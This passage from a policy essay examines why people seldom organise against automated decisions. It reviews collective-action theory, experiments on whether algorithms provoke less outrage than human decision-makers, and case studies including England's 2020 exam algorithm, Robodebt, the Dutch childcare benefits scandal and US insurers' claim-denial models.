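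Part of their success fits the theory. Some groups gave their members selective incentives, such as calendars and discounts. Large foundations funded other groups' early work. Several environmental laws also let groups recover their lawyers' fees, which they used to pay for the next case. A lawyer who could keep a quarter of the $30 million owed to the overcharged borrowers would earn $7.5 million, so she would have a reason to organise them that no borrower has. Lawyers did much the same in the Workday case. But if delegation costs nobody any money, a lawyer has no payout to take a share of.

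The rest fits Olson's theory less well. Melnick thinks the groups depended in the long run on people who wanted to serve a cause. Members gave small sums to save a rainforest or defeat a politician, and talented staff worked for low pay. Olson had conceded that his theory was not very useful for movements of this kind.

Advocates also changed what politicians had to fear. Arnold's main example of an instigator was Ralph Nader, who campaigned for consumers in the 1960s and 1970s. Instead of organising consumers, which Arnold considered nearly impossible, Nader labelled votes in Congress as for or against them. Journalists spread the labels, and rival candidates used them at elections. After he had done this a few times, the threat of a label was often enough to influence legislators. Environmental groups copied him by naming the legislators with the worst records "The Dirty Dozen".

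Journalists were sympathetic to environmental activists. In a survey Melnick cites, 69% named activists as a reliable source on the environment, and 27% named business. Greg Wetstone of the Natural Resources Defense Council said, "When the media pays attention, we win." He added that his side lost when an issue was highly technical or people settled it in private. This is very close to Culpepper's theory.

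Courts gave these groups influence that did not depend on public attention. The Sierra Club won a case about protecting places where the air was still clean, and Melnick thinks Congress would probably never have considered a program to do this without that case. Citizens could also sue to enforce the law. This influence mattered because, as the political scientist Marver Bernstein observed in 1955, most regulation begins in a short burst of public anger, then people lose interest and the regulator gradually gives in to the industry.

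The groups also had help from politicians and business. In 1970, President Nixon and Senator Edmund Muskie, a likely rival for the presidency, tried to outdo each other on clean air. In 1977, producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states supported requiring pollution-control equipment because the rule protected them from competition from cleaner western coal. The economist Bruce Yandle calls such coalitions "Baptists and bootleggers", because Baptists support closing bars on Sundays on principle and bootleggers profit from it. A campaign against delegation might find similar business allies among companies that sell human advice or inspect other companies' models.

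Campaigners against delegation could copy much of this by suing agencies, rating politicians and looking for journalists who will follow a technical story. The message would be harder to copy. Melnick notes that instigators do best when they can promise benefits to many people and make an outsider pay. Smog was visible, people feared cancer, and advocates could say that the car industry would pay. Someone campaigning to return lending decisions to loan officers would have to admit that loans might take longer and cost more, and could not promise that any particular applicant would do better.

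### Would it be enough to tell people?

The theories differ most clearly on what would happen if every refusal letter had to state that a model had made the decision. Olson's theory predicts very little change, because a borrower with $6 at stake would know exactly whom to blame but still have no reason to spend $50 on a campaign. Wilson's theory predicts the same until an entrepreneur takes up the borrower's cause.

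Arnold's and Culpepper's theories leave more room for change. In Arnold's, the letter would provide the connection now missing between the refusal and the model, and an instigator could use it to make politicians nervous without asking anyone to march. In Culpepper's, managers would lose some of their influence if enough voters came to care. Bachrach and Baratz would expect the effect to depend on whether applicants had somewhere to complain and thought anyone would treat the complaint as legitimate.

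The public tolerates credit scores even though American lenders already have to disclose them, which supports Olson's theory. The other theories could still be true, because disclosure has rarely come with an instigator who wanted to end automated scoring. A better test would send some rejected applicants the new letter and others the ordinary one, then put an organiser in touch with some people in each group. If only the organiser made a difference, a lack of information was not the main obstacle.

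Differences in stakes and organisation also cannot explain why respondents in Baccini and colleagues' study objected more to offshoring than to automation, since the dismissed workers would lose the same amount either way. People's objections evidently depend on how they judge the cause of a loss as well as on its size.

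## Are people less angry when a machine decides?

Psychologists use the term "algorithmic outrage deficit" for the hypothesis that people are less angry at software than at a person who does the same wrong. If this is true, delegating decisions to software might meet little resistance, because anger can get people to join a protest, as Klandermans argues. Experiments on sexist hiring support the hypothesis, but experiments on blaming public officials do not, and people tend to judge decisions made by software as less fair.

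### Sexist hiring by a person or an algorithm

Bigman, Wilson and colleagues tested the hypothesis in eight studies with more than 3,900 participants, mostly in the United States but also in Canada and Norway (*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*, 2022). They based their scenarios on a recruiting tool that Amazon developed and then scrapped, which marked down applications containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain".

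In the main experiment, people read about a technology company that hired almost no women as software engineers. An outside audit had traced the problem to the first stage of hiring, where every application got between one and five stars and only the best-rated went on to a committee. Half the participants read that a human resources specialist had given women lower ratings, and half read that an algorithm had. They then rated their anger, outrage and disgust at the discrimination from 0 to 100. The average was 73.4 for the specialist and 61.1 for the algorithm.

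The difference in anger between the two groups had a Cohen's d of 0.42. Cohen's d is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who had read about the specialist would be angrier roughly 62% of the time.

Four of the studies compared a person directly with an algorithm on outrage or liability:

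| Participants | What they rated | Person | Algorithm | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 770 Americans | Outrage (0–100) | 73.4 | 61.1 | 0.42 |
| 155 Norwegian technology workers | Outrage (1–7) | 6.60 | 6.16 | 0.34 |
| Americans and Canadians, told that it happened at Amazon | Outrage (1–7) | 5.85 | 5.52 | 0.28 |
| 225 American and Canadian men | Company's liability for intentional discrimination (0–100) | 66.6 | 49.1 | 0.61 |

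These differences are real but modest, and people who read about the algorithm were still angry. Bigman and colleagues also ran five supplementary experiments, in which d ranged from 0.26 to 0.80. The 0.26 came from the largest sample, 1,503 people in Britain, and the 0.80 from the smallest, 122 people. Small samples often exaggerate effects, so the true figure is probably nearer the bottom of that range. In two of the eight main studies, the difference in outrage became statistically significant only after the researchers recruited more people. They had registered these additions in advance, and the results remained significant after a correction for repeated testing.

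### Does the difference come from motive?

Bigman and colleagues think people are less angry at software because they see it as less prejudiced. Participants in the main experiment also rated how sexist the specialist or the algorithm was and how much it disliked women. The specialist scored 74.7 and the algorithm 59.4. Once the researchers controlled for this difference, the remaining gap in outrage was not significant. The algorithm's score was still above the middle of the scale, so participants did not see it as free of prejudice.

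This correlation doesn't prove that motive causes the anger, so the researchers varied the apparent motive. They told some participants that the algorithm came from a company founded and run by men, with a reputation for hostility to women. Outrage then averaged 5.83 out of 7, almost the same as for a human recruiter. It averaged 4.96 when the company was said to be run by women and to pay both sexes equally. Participants evidently judged the algorithm partly by the people behind it, though they may just have disliked the sexist company. An employer could exploit this by buying its software from a supplier with a good reputation.

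In another experiment, the researchers described the algorithm either as a calculating tool or as something humanlike that forms tastes and opinions. As expected, people thought the humanlike version was more prejudiced, but they were no angrier at it. The researchers suggest that people also trust and forgive a humanlike machine more, which would offset the extra anger.

Ignorance about AI does not seem to explain the deficit. The Norwegian technology workers who said they knew more about AI showed a larger gap between their anger at a person and their anger at an algorithm.

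### Anger at the company

People who want to stop an employer using software have to direct their anger at the employer, and leaving the decision to a machine reduces that anger less reliably. In one experiment, Bigman and colleagues measured outrage at the company before and after participants learned about discrimination in its screening of applications. When participants knew only who had done the screening, their outrage averaged 23.6 out of 100 for an algorithm and 11.4 for a specialist. After they learned about the discrimination, the averages rose to 64.5 and 60.2, a difference that was not statistically significant. The discrimination added less anger when an algorithm was responsible, but participants were already angrier at the company for using one.

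The first measurement comes unusually close to testing how people react to delegation itself, because participants had not yet heard of any harm. Their score of 23.6 out of 100 suggests they mildly disapproved. They were far angrier about the discrimination.

When participants compared two companies that discriminated, they judged the one that used an algorithm slightly less harshly (54.4 versus 59.7). They also gave a company less credit for hiring unusually many women if an algorithm was responsible.

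The largest effect in the table, on legal liability, needs careful interpretation because the researchers told participants that the lawsuit required proof of intentional prejudice. Anyone who thinks software cannot be prejudiced in the way a person can would naturally find the company less liable under that rule. Other discrimination claims, such as the age claim against Workday, do not depend on intent, so a juror could accept one without believing the software was prejudiced.

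People who are less outraged may still demand as much from a company. The Norwegian workers were less outraged by the algorithm, but Bigman and colleagues found no significant difference in how strongly they thought the company should apologise, carry out an audit or try to hire more women. With only 155 people, the study could have missed a small difference.

Most participants in these studies were bystanders. In the British sample, men were clearly less outraged when an algorithm discriminated against women, while the reduction among women was smaller and just short of significance. Sarial-Abi and Giannetti (2026), in *Like Human, Like Algorithm*, studied members of groups that suffer discrimination, including racial minorities, women and older adults. They reacted more negatively to a company when its algorithm seemed to sort people into social groups as a human would, for instance by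 using postcodes as a stand-in for race. They did not react this way when the algorithm relied on factual statistics about a group. This fits the result for sexist programmers, where anger also rose when the algorithm seemed more like a biased person. The study does not settle whether the victims would have been angrier at an actual person.

### Do officials escape blame by using software?

Legal scholars have worried that a judge could avoid blame for a bad decision by pointing to an algorithm's advice. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) tested this with 4,188 Americans in three samples. Participants read about a judge who gave a repeat drunk driver probation instead of prison. The driver then drove drunk again and killed a pedestrian. Some participants read that the judge had decided alone, and others that the judge had followed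 or rejected an algorithm's advice. In the first two samples, some read instead about advice from a probation officer, or from both an officer and an algorithm.

Participants blamed the algorithm, but this did not reduce the blame they placed on the judge. In the first two samples, a judge who followed the algorithm's advice got about 9 points more blame on a 100-point scale than a judge who had decided alone. A judge who rejected advice to imprison the driver got about 6 points more. These effects were small, did not depend on whether the advice came from software or a person, and did not change whether participants would vote for the judge. In the third sample, the effects were smaller and not statistically significant.

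Ozer and colleagues found some evidence that people saw a judge who followed the algorithm as neglecting a duty to think independently. One participant explained that judges should use their own judgment because "they hold the office". The researchers acknowledge that the statistical evidence for this explanation is fairly fragile. If it is right, the public might also have little sympathy for a loan officer once they found out that the officer signs whatever a model recommends.

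Officials may still behave as if software protects them from blame. Ozer and colleagues cite research by Albright on bail hearings in Kentucky, where a lenient recommendation from an algorithm made judges about 50% more likely to be lenient in borderline cases. Albright thinks the judges expected part of the blame for a mistake to fall on the recommendation. Even if voters would not have excused them, judges who expect less blame will still defer to the software.

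Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025) tested the outrage deficit's prediction about responsibility more directly in *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*. In their preregistered survey experiment, 2,483 people in the Netherlands read about discrimination in a public service by either a person or an algorithm. Participants held the public body no less responsible when an algorithm had discriminated.

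However, participants held the public body more responsible when it had developed the algorithm itself than when an outside company had. Ozer and colleagues note that most algorithms in American government come from private companies, because agencies lack the money and engineers to build their own. People may therefore hold agencies less responsible under the usual arrangement. An agency that buys its software can also blame the supplier, which makes it harder to trace a bad decision to any one official.

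In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), too, people directed their anger at the humans behind the software. Participants who thought a decision was unfair or harmful blamed the AI system's designers and users more, but blamed the system itself little or no more. Whether the system could explain its decisions did not affect how much participants blamed the designers, the users or the system.

### Why the experiments disagree

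The studies of outrage and blame differ in several ways that could explain their results:

| | Bigman and colleagues | Ozer and colleagues | Alon-Barkat and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Sex discrimination in hiring | Release of a driver who then killed someone | Discrimination in a public service |
| Organisation | Company | Court | Public body |
| Role of software | Replaced a person | Advised a person | Replaced a person |
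| Main rating | Outrage | Blame | Responsibility |
| Country | Mostly United States | United States | Netherlands |
| Published | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
| Judged less harshly with software? | Mostly yes | No | No |

The judge's case is the easiest to reconcile with the hiring studies. Nobody suspected the judge of prejudice, so people had no reason to prefer software for being unprejudiced. A person also made the final decision in every version of the story. The experiment therefore concerns an official taking a machine's advice rather than a machine taking over from a biased person, which is the situation the outrage deficit describes.

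The Dutch experiment is harder to reconcile because it also compared discrimination by a person with discrimination by an algorithm. One possible reason is that people can hold a public body responsible for an algorithm's discrimination without being outraged, since nobody thinks the algorithm is malicious. The Norwegian workers' answers fit this explanation, since they were less outraged but wanted much the same from the company. But American participants also judged companies slightly less harshly overall when an algorithm had discriminated, so whether a study asked about outrage or responsibility probably does not explain everything.

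People may also expect more of the state than of a company. A rejected job applicant can apply elsewhere, but someone who needs a public benefit usually has only one agency to ask. None of these experiments tested this by telling people the same story about a company and a public agency.

The Netherlands is an unusual place to ask about algorithms and discrimination because a scandal over childcare benefits had made the subject national news. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, suggest that the scandal made Dutch civil servants more aware of algorithmic bias. It may have done the same for the public. But the scandal cannot explain the results for the American judge. Those results came from surveys in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so a general change in attitudes since then cannot explain them either.

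A larger experiment could vary the organisation, the type of wrong and the question asked in one survey run in both countries. Until then, the outrage deficit is best treated as a finding about bystanders' anger at discrimination in hiring. It may not extend to a refused loan or a benefit that an agency stops by mistake.

### Less biased but also less fair

Other experiments seem to contradict the outrage deficit. Treyger, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm*, asked 5,000 Americans about a well-qualified applicant who did not get a job after submitting a CV and a video interview. When human resources staff assessed the applicant, 23.4% of participants called the process unfair, compared with 65.3% when an AI algorithm made the assessment. In a second story, an agency refused unemployment benefits to an eligible person on suspicion of fraud. The process seemed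 unfair to 41.5% when officials ran it and to 70% when an algorithm did.

People's reasons help explain the apparent contradiction. In the hiring story, 79.8% thought the algorithm might miss the best candidates, while 59.8% thought the human staff might. People also thought the algorithm was less transparent. They saw hardly any difference in bias, though among those who called the hiring process unfair, more suspected bias when humans had decided (73%) than when the algorithm had (63.4%). When asked about decisions in general, a majority thought AI was less biased than humans but also less accurate.

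People therefore seem to expect prejudice from a human recruiter and mistakes from a machine. The outrage experiments used a wrong that people associate with human prejudice, which made the algorithm look better by comparison. Treyger and colleagues did not say why the applicant was rejected, so participants could suspect whatever reason they thought most likely.

This explanation does not fit every result. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, showed people individual loan applicants with a prediction of whether each would repay. The predictions were identical, but some participants thought they came from a human analyst and others from a statistical model. People found the model's predictions less accurate, less fair and harder to interpret, and this difference appeared as soon as they had seen one mistake. In some versions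 the mistakes were biased against women, which tended to widen the difference. If people always excused software for bias, it should have narrowed.

Participants in the loan experiment judged fairness, which may not follow anger closely. When Bigman and colleagues asked about fairness in their two-stage experiment, participants thought the company's hiring equally unfair whether a person or an algorithm had discriminated. People can find a model's decision less fair than a person's and still be less angry about it, much as they resent a cheating referee more than a faulty stopwatch.

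Dislike of automated decisions also seems to have grown as people learned more about AI. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) surveyed representative samples of the Swiss population, with 1,514 people early in 2022 and 1,488 in the summer of 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. They asked about seven decisions, including whether to give someone a loan and whom to invite to a job interview. Averaged across the seven, the share who found it "not acceptable at all" for AI to decide rose from 23.87% to 30.09%. The share who wanted only humans involved rose from 18.04% to 25.52%.

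The timing suggests that the spread of generative AI changed people's minds, but two surveys cannot rule out other causes. Opinion also depends heavily on the question. In *Who is the fairest of them all?*, a survey of 958 people representative of Dutch adults, most assumed that AI would make fairer decisions than humans. People are more likely to think of a neutral calculator when asked a general question like this, and of a mistake when they read about a good applicant who is turned down for a job.

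### How can people dislike automated decisions and not oppose them?

In these surveys and experiments, the researchers told everyone whether a person or software was deciding, which people often don't learn in real decisions. Participants in the main outrage experiment were also told that an audit had proved the algorithm discriminated. A real applicant usually receives only a rejection. If 1,000 people lose out because of a biased model and 50 find out, at most 50 of them can be angry at the model. The other 950 may blame the employer, the job market or themselves.

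The outrage deficit and this lack of information are separate obstacles. Bigman and colleagues warn that discrimination by algorithms could "go unnoticed and unopposed", but their experiments concern only whether it goes unopposed. The gap in outrage they found, between 73 and 61 on a 100-point scale, looks too small to explain on its own why so few people protest against automated decisions. An average of 61 would be plenty of anger for a campaign if the people who felt it were real applicants who knew about one another.

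Some delegation may look like what the public asked for. In the second Swiss survey, the most popular arrangement, chosen in 40.61% of answers, was for a human to decide with advice from AI. Another 26.07% were for AI to decide while a human always checked the decision and intervened if necessary, and only 6.67% were for AI to decide alone. From the outside, a lender whose officers sign the model's recommendations without reading the files appears to offer the most popular option. Many applicants who learned that the lender uses AI would object only if they also learned that the human review was nominal.

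Even people who know what happened may do no more than disapprove. Rating an imaginary company has no consequences for participants, and they do not have to weigh the issue against their rent or their health. Treyger and colleagues did ask people what they would do if the decision had happened to them, including whether they would appeal, sue or join a class action. They were, if anything, slightly more willing to take legal action against an AI decision than a human one. This is evidence against the idea that people would excuse a decision because software made it, but the petition experiment by Battiston and colleagues showed that such intentions are a poor guide to behaviour.

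None of the experiments comparing software with people measured actual protests, complaints or lawsuits, so they cannot show whether outrage that is 12 points lower would mean fewer people at a demonstration, or whether the greater sense of unfairness would draw more. The two effects could also offset each other.

Treyger and colleagues found one sign that disapproval might grow if people heard about more cases. Of the participants who had already read about the AI rejecting a job applicant, 74.4% called the automated refusal of benefits unfair, compared with 65.4% of those who had first read about human recruiters. Reading about a human recruiter's decision hardly changed how participants judged a human benefits officer's. People seem to hold one algorithm's bad decision against the next algorithm more than they hold a recruiter's against a benefits officer.

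## When have automated decisions provoked a revolt?

Automated decisions have provoked serious public opposition over exam grades in Britain, welfare debts in Australia, childcare benefits in the Netherlands and medical care in the United States. These cases are the strongest evidence against the claim that people do not organise against delegation. But in all four, people objected to a harm they could see, and few asked for an end to automated decisions. British ministers withdrew the automated grades within days, while the Australian and Dutch governments resisted for years.

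### Exam grades in 2020

In March 2020, ministers closed British schools because of COVID-19 and cancelled the summer exams. Universities still needed A-level grades, which English pupils usually get at 18, to decide whom to admit. The government told England's exam regulator, Ofqual, to produce grades without exams and to keep them roughly in line with earlier years.

The Independent's *A-level exam chaos* explains that teachers estimated a grade for every pupil in every subject and ranked the pupils who had the same estimate. In larger classes, Ofqual's model used the rankings but not the estimates. It calculated how many pupils should get each grade from the school's recent results and the current pupils' earlier exam marks, then assigned those grades in rank order. If a class of 20 was allotted only two grades of A or above, the pupil who ranked third got a B at best, however good her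 work was. In very small classes the teachers' estimates stood, which helped private schools because they have more small classes.

English pupils received their results on Thursday 13 August. The model had lowered about 39% of the teachers' grades, some 280,000 in all, and many pupils learned the same morning that they had lost a university place. The BBC's Northern Ireland website ran the headline "Dreams ruined by an algorithm", according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *The exams algorithm story is about more than just exams*. Pupils protested outside the education ministry in London, and one of them, Curtis Parfitt-Ford, started a petition. On Monday 17 August the government gave in and let pupils have their teachers' grades.

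The model's results reached everyone at once, so nobody had to expose it. Scotland had also gone through the same dispute a week earlier, with results on 4 August and a reversal on 11 August, so English pupils knew protest could work.

Wales and Northern Ireland went back to the schools' grades too. The Office for Statistics Regulation says in *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* that a key cause of the anger was a belief that the models had put poorer pupils at a disadvantage. The exam authorities had checked for this and found that the gaps between groups had not widened. But they had checked few individual results and expected the appeals process to deal with any problems. A model can treat large groups evenly and still give an excellent pupil at a weak school a grade her teachers would know was wrong.

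Outsiders had little chance to point this out in advance. The authorities did not publish their full methods until results day, and Ofqual had turned down help from experts who refused to sign a confidentiality agreement, as PublicTechnology reported.

### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme to recover suspected welfare overpayments. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Before the scheme, a computer compared the income that recipients had reported with yearly figures from the tax office, and staff investigated about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year. If necessary, they asked employers for pay records.

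Robodebt automated most of this work. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), an official inquiry, explained how in an overview that Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints:

1. Software compared the tax office's figure for a person's earnings with what she had reported to the benefits agency.
2. If the figures differed, the agency told her to go online and explain.
3. If she did not reply, or simply confirmed the tax office's figure, the software divided the earnings equally among the fortnights in the period her employer had given, which was often the whole year.
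4. If the average for a fortnight was higher than she could earn without losing benefits, the software treated her as overpaid and raised a debt. It could also add a 10% penalty.

Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 from July to December, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half of the financial year. She truthfully reported no income for those 13 fortnights. The software averaged her earnings to A$1,000 for each of the year's 26 fortnights and billed her for benefits she had been entitled to. She might need payslips from five years earlier to disprove the debt, although the agency's website had told people to keep them for six months.

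The agency ran pilots in 2015, fully launched the online system in September 2016, and was soon sending 20,000 letters a week. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. Many first heard of their debt from a debt collector, because the agency had written to an old address.

The public objected within about three months of Robodebt's full launch. Over Christmas, newspapers and social media carried many stories of wrong debts, and campaigners collected more under the slogan #NotMyDebt. The national council for welfare charities wrote to the minister. In January a benefits officer told a journalist that colleagues had warned managers about incorrect debts, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*.

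The government attacked its critics and kept the system running. In 2014, government lawyers had warned that averaging might not be lawful. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asked about the warning in 2017, officials falsely told him they had since changed the plan to fix the problem. His report concluded that the system was lawful, and ministers quoted it for the next two years.

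Several people appealed to a tribunal and won, on the grounds that an average cannot prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The department corrected each winner's debt and kept using averaging for everyone else. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, so other recipients could not easily learn of them. Two Federal Court cases in 2019 led the government to seek advice from its most senior legal adviser, who said that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The minister stopped the practice on 19 November 2019, almost three years after the outcry.

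By then the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). The judge also referred to many documented deaths connected to the debts.

The government announced refunds in 2020 and agreed to pay another A$112 million in a settlement. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court judge who approved the settlement saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy. The royal commission later uncovered documents that weakened that view and supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared. In June 2026 the court approved a further A$475 million in compensation.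 About 125,000 people had registered for a share, according to The New Daily (2026).

Few individuals have faced consequences. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) investigated six people and found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had misled colleagues preparing the proposal for cabinet, and the other had misled the Ombudsman. The commission did not refer either to prosecutors because it thought there was too little admissible evidence.

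### Dutch childcare benefits

Dutch parents can claim a childcare allowance from the tax authority. Between 2004 and 2019, the authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of them of fraud and demanded back everything they had received, sometimes over tiny mistakes, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). Families lost their homes, and social workers took more than 1,600 children away from affected parents.

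From 2013 the authority used a risk model to help choose which applications to investigate. The model scored each application on several dozen indicators, including the applicant's income, her citizenship and the distance between her home and the nursery (Sattlegger, Van Den Hoven and Bharosa, *Designing for Responsibility*, 2022). It adjusted itself using past applications, both correct and incorrect. An official had to review anyone the model flagged but received no explanation of the high score (Amnesty International, *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms*, 2021).

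Officials did much of the damage in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal without software. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a House of Representatives inquiry, focused on three practices. Under the "all or nothing" approach, a parent who had received €10,000 and could not account for €200 might have to repay the full €10,000. Officials also acted against whole groups of parents, knowing that some were honest, and refused payment plans to those they accused of malice or gross negligence. The inquiry's remit excluded the risk profiles that used nationality. Many parents would have suffered under the same rules if officials had chosen every case themselves, so the scandal is weaker evidence about delegation than its reputation as a case of a discriminatory algorithm suggests.

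Civil servants warned in August 2013 that full repayment was a harsh penalty for parents who had not understood the rules. In 2017, the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of several hundred families, but the government regarded this as an isolated case. From 2018, a lawyer for some of the parents, two members of parliament and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws publicised the wider problem. In October 2019, the highest administrative court stopped supporting the all-or-nothing approach to repayment.

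The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Two months later, Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party again won the most seats. Voters may have disapproved of what happened to the parents but cared more about other issues, such as the pandemic.

The state has compensated 44,000 people as victims, but officials and other sources told the newspaper *NRC* that at least 20,000 of them were not (NL Times, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, 2026).

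### Refusals of medical care

American health insurers can refuse to pay for treatment they consider unnecessary. Some use software for part of this judgement and have a doctor sign the refusal. In March 2023, ProPublica described a system called PxDx at the insurer Cigna. It flagged claims where the test or treatment was not on Cigna's list for the patient's diagnosis, and the company's doctors could reject these claims in batches without opening a patient's file. Over two months in 2022, they rejected more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, so the human review was nominal. Patients could still be billed for the rejected claims. Cigna said the system sped up payments to doctors and did not deny anyone care, since the patients had already had the treatment.

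UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, used a model called nH Predict to estimate how many days older patients leaving hospital would need in a nursing home. The model compared each patient with records of millions of earlier ones. In 2023 the news site STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep stays within 1% of the model's estimate. Families sued that November, saying the company had stopped paying for care that doctors considered necessary. UnitedHealth answered that the model was only a guide and that doctors made the coverage decisions.

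A Senate subcommittee found in 2024 that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The company automated more of the process during those years, but the figures do not show how many refusals were wrong or how many resulted from the software.

The families' lawyers say that patients win over 90% of appeals against these refusals, but that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. At those rates, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals, and the company would have to reverse only about 18 decisions. The people who appeal may have unusually strong cases, so the success rate does not mean that 90% of all refusals are mistakes.

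In February 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the families' case to continue. The revolt against insurers' software has so far been mainly lawsuits, investigations and new state laws, and it has not led to a sudden reversal like the one over exam grades.

### Why were some revolts so slow?

How long a system survives depends on how long people take to object and on how long the institution then resists:

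| System | In use from | Wide public outcry | Main reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| English exam grades | 13 August 2020 | 13 August 2020 | 17 August 2020 |
| Robodebt | 2015, fully from September 2016 | December 2016 | November 2019 |
| Dutch childcare benefits | 2004, with the risk model from 2013 | 2018 | October 2019 |
| UnitedHealth's nH Predict | About 2019 | 2023 | None known |

Most of the delay in the Dutch case came before the public outcry, while most of the Robodebt delay came after it. Publicity alone would therefore have helped Dutch parents in 2013 much more than Australians in 2017, when Robodebt was already widely known.

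Five conditions might make a revolt faster:

| Condition | Exam grades | Robodebt | Dutch benefits | US insurers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone harmed on the same day | Yes | No | No | No |
| A known person or body to blame | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Victims can find each other | Easily | Online | Some could | Rarely |
| Victims have political standing | Yes | Little | Little | Some |
| Easy to undo | Yes | At a high cost | At a high cost | Case by case |

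The exam grades met all five conditions, so comparing them with the other cases cannot show which conditions mattered. The events within each case are more informative.

Being harmed on the same day helped the pupils protest, as did the deadline set by universities about to fill their places. Robodebt had no single results day, but the agency sent letters quickly enough to cause an outcry. By January 2017, roughly 131,000 people had gone through the online system, and 99,404 of them (76%) had averaged debts. At the old rate of 20,000 investigations a year, staff would have needed more than six years to deal with all 131,000. Automation made the harm easier to see by compressing it into a few months.

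Knowing which body to blame was not enough. The Robodebt letters carried the benefits agency's name, but the scheme still lasted until 2019. Dutch parents had more difficulty working out whom to blame because several ministries shared responsibility. An American patient knows which insurer refused to pay but may not know that software was involved.

Pupils could compare grades with their classmates within minutes. Australians had to find one another online, and some Dutch parents were connected because they had used the same childminding agency. A patient recovering from a stroke in a nursing home has little chance of meeting others whose care ended early because of the same model. But contact between victims seems to have helped start revolts more than it helped them succeed, since neither the Australians nor the Dutch parents got quick results.

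Political standing probably explains much of the resistance after the outcry. Nobody had accused the pupils of cheating, and their parents included voters of every party, while governments treated welfare recipients as suspects. In 2015 Scott Morrison, the Australian minister responsible for social security and later prime minister, said he planned to be a "strong welfare cop". The royal commission found that welfare fraud was tiny. In the Netherlands, according to a second inquiry, the House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), members of parliament and journalists had themselves pressed for a tough policy on fraud. In that climate, the fraud hunt could continue for years "largely unnoticed", according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people* (2024).

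Ministers could undo the exam results in four days because the schools had already submitted a complete set of replacement grades. Lower grades also saved the government nothing. The Australian government, by contrast, expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years from the package that included Robodebt. Dutch officials budgeted for money they would recover from parents, which gave them a reason to look for fraud where there was none. An insurer saves money whenever it refuses a claim. The exam revolt may therefore have been faster than the others because the government had no savings to protect, or because everyone was harmed on the same day. Both explanations fit the four cases equally well, and four cases are too few to choose between them.

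Appeals may have prolonged some of the systems. When one of the Australians who went to court in 2019 challenged her debt, the department recalculated it as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. Insurers can likewise give way to the few patients who appeal and leave their other refusals in place. A right of appeal helps the people who use it, but it also means that those most willing to fight are no longer part of the group that might have organised.

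### Did people object to delegation or to the results?

The exam protests look most like a revolt against delegation. Pupils chanted against the algorithm, and the government replaced its grades with teachers' estimates. But in England, pupils could keep the algorithm's grade if it was higher than their teacher's estimate. If the protesters had objected to software deciding grades at all, this exception should have bothered them, but hardly anyone complained about it.

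Critics of Robodebt mostly objected to wrong debts and to the way the agency pursued them. In its letter of December 2016, the welfare council complained about averaging, penalties, demands for old payslips, technical faults and debt collection without warning. Its complaint that staff gave people too little help was partly an objection to removing humans from the process. The royal commission recommended more face-to-face support, but it did not call for an end to automated decisions. It wanted the government to tell people when software was making decisions, explain how it worked and give them a clear way to seek review. It also wanted outside experts to be able to inspect the rules and algorithms, and an official body to be able to audit them.

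The second Dutch inquiry similarly recommended a right to personal contact with the government and better safeguards for the use of data. Amnesty's first demand after the scandal was a legal ban on using nationality and ethnicity in risk scores, according to Koning and Abdul-Aliyeva in *Amnesty International calls to ban discriminatory algorithms in its report Xenophobic Machines*. An authority could comply with such a ban and still let a model choose whom to investigate.

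Some campaigners have since tried to end risk scoring rather than just correct it. In October 2024, Amnesty International and 14 other groups asked France's highest administrative court to stop the national family benefits agency from scoring claimants for risk. The groups oppose a form of delegation, but this opposition comes from professional advocates rather than large numbers of claimants.

Part of the case against UnitedHealth also concerns who decides. The judge let the families pursue a claim for breach of contract because the company had stated in its policy documents that clinical staff and doctors would make decisions about coverage. Under that argument, the company could have broken its promise by letting software decide, even if a doctor would have reached the same answer. But the families went to court because patients had lost care or paid for it themselves, and they probably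 would never have read the documents so closely otherwise.

China may offer a better example of people objecting before a system had done much harm. In September 2020, a public outcry stopped the launch of a pilot app in the city of Suzhou that would have given residents a "civility score", according to Hertie School. Residents may have objected more to the surveillance, or to a government grading their behaviour, than to software doing the grading. People can also easily imagine receiving a score, whereas a model that ranks files for an official is hidden from them.

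### Did the institutions delegate less afterwards?
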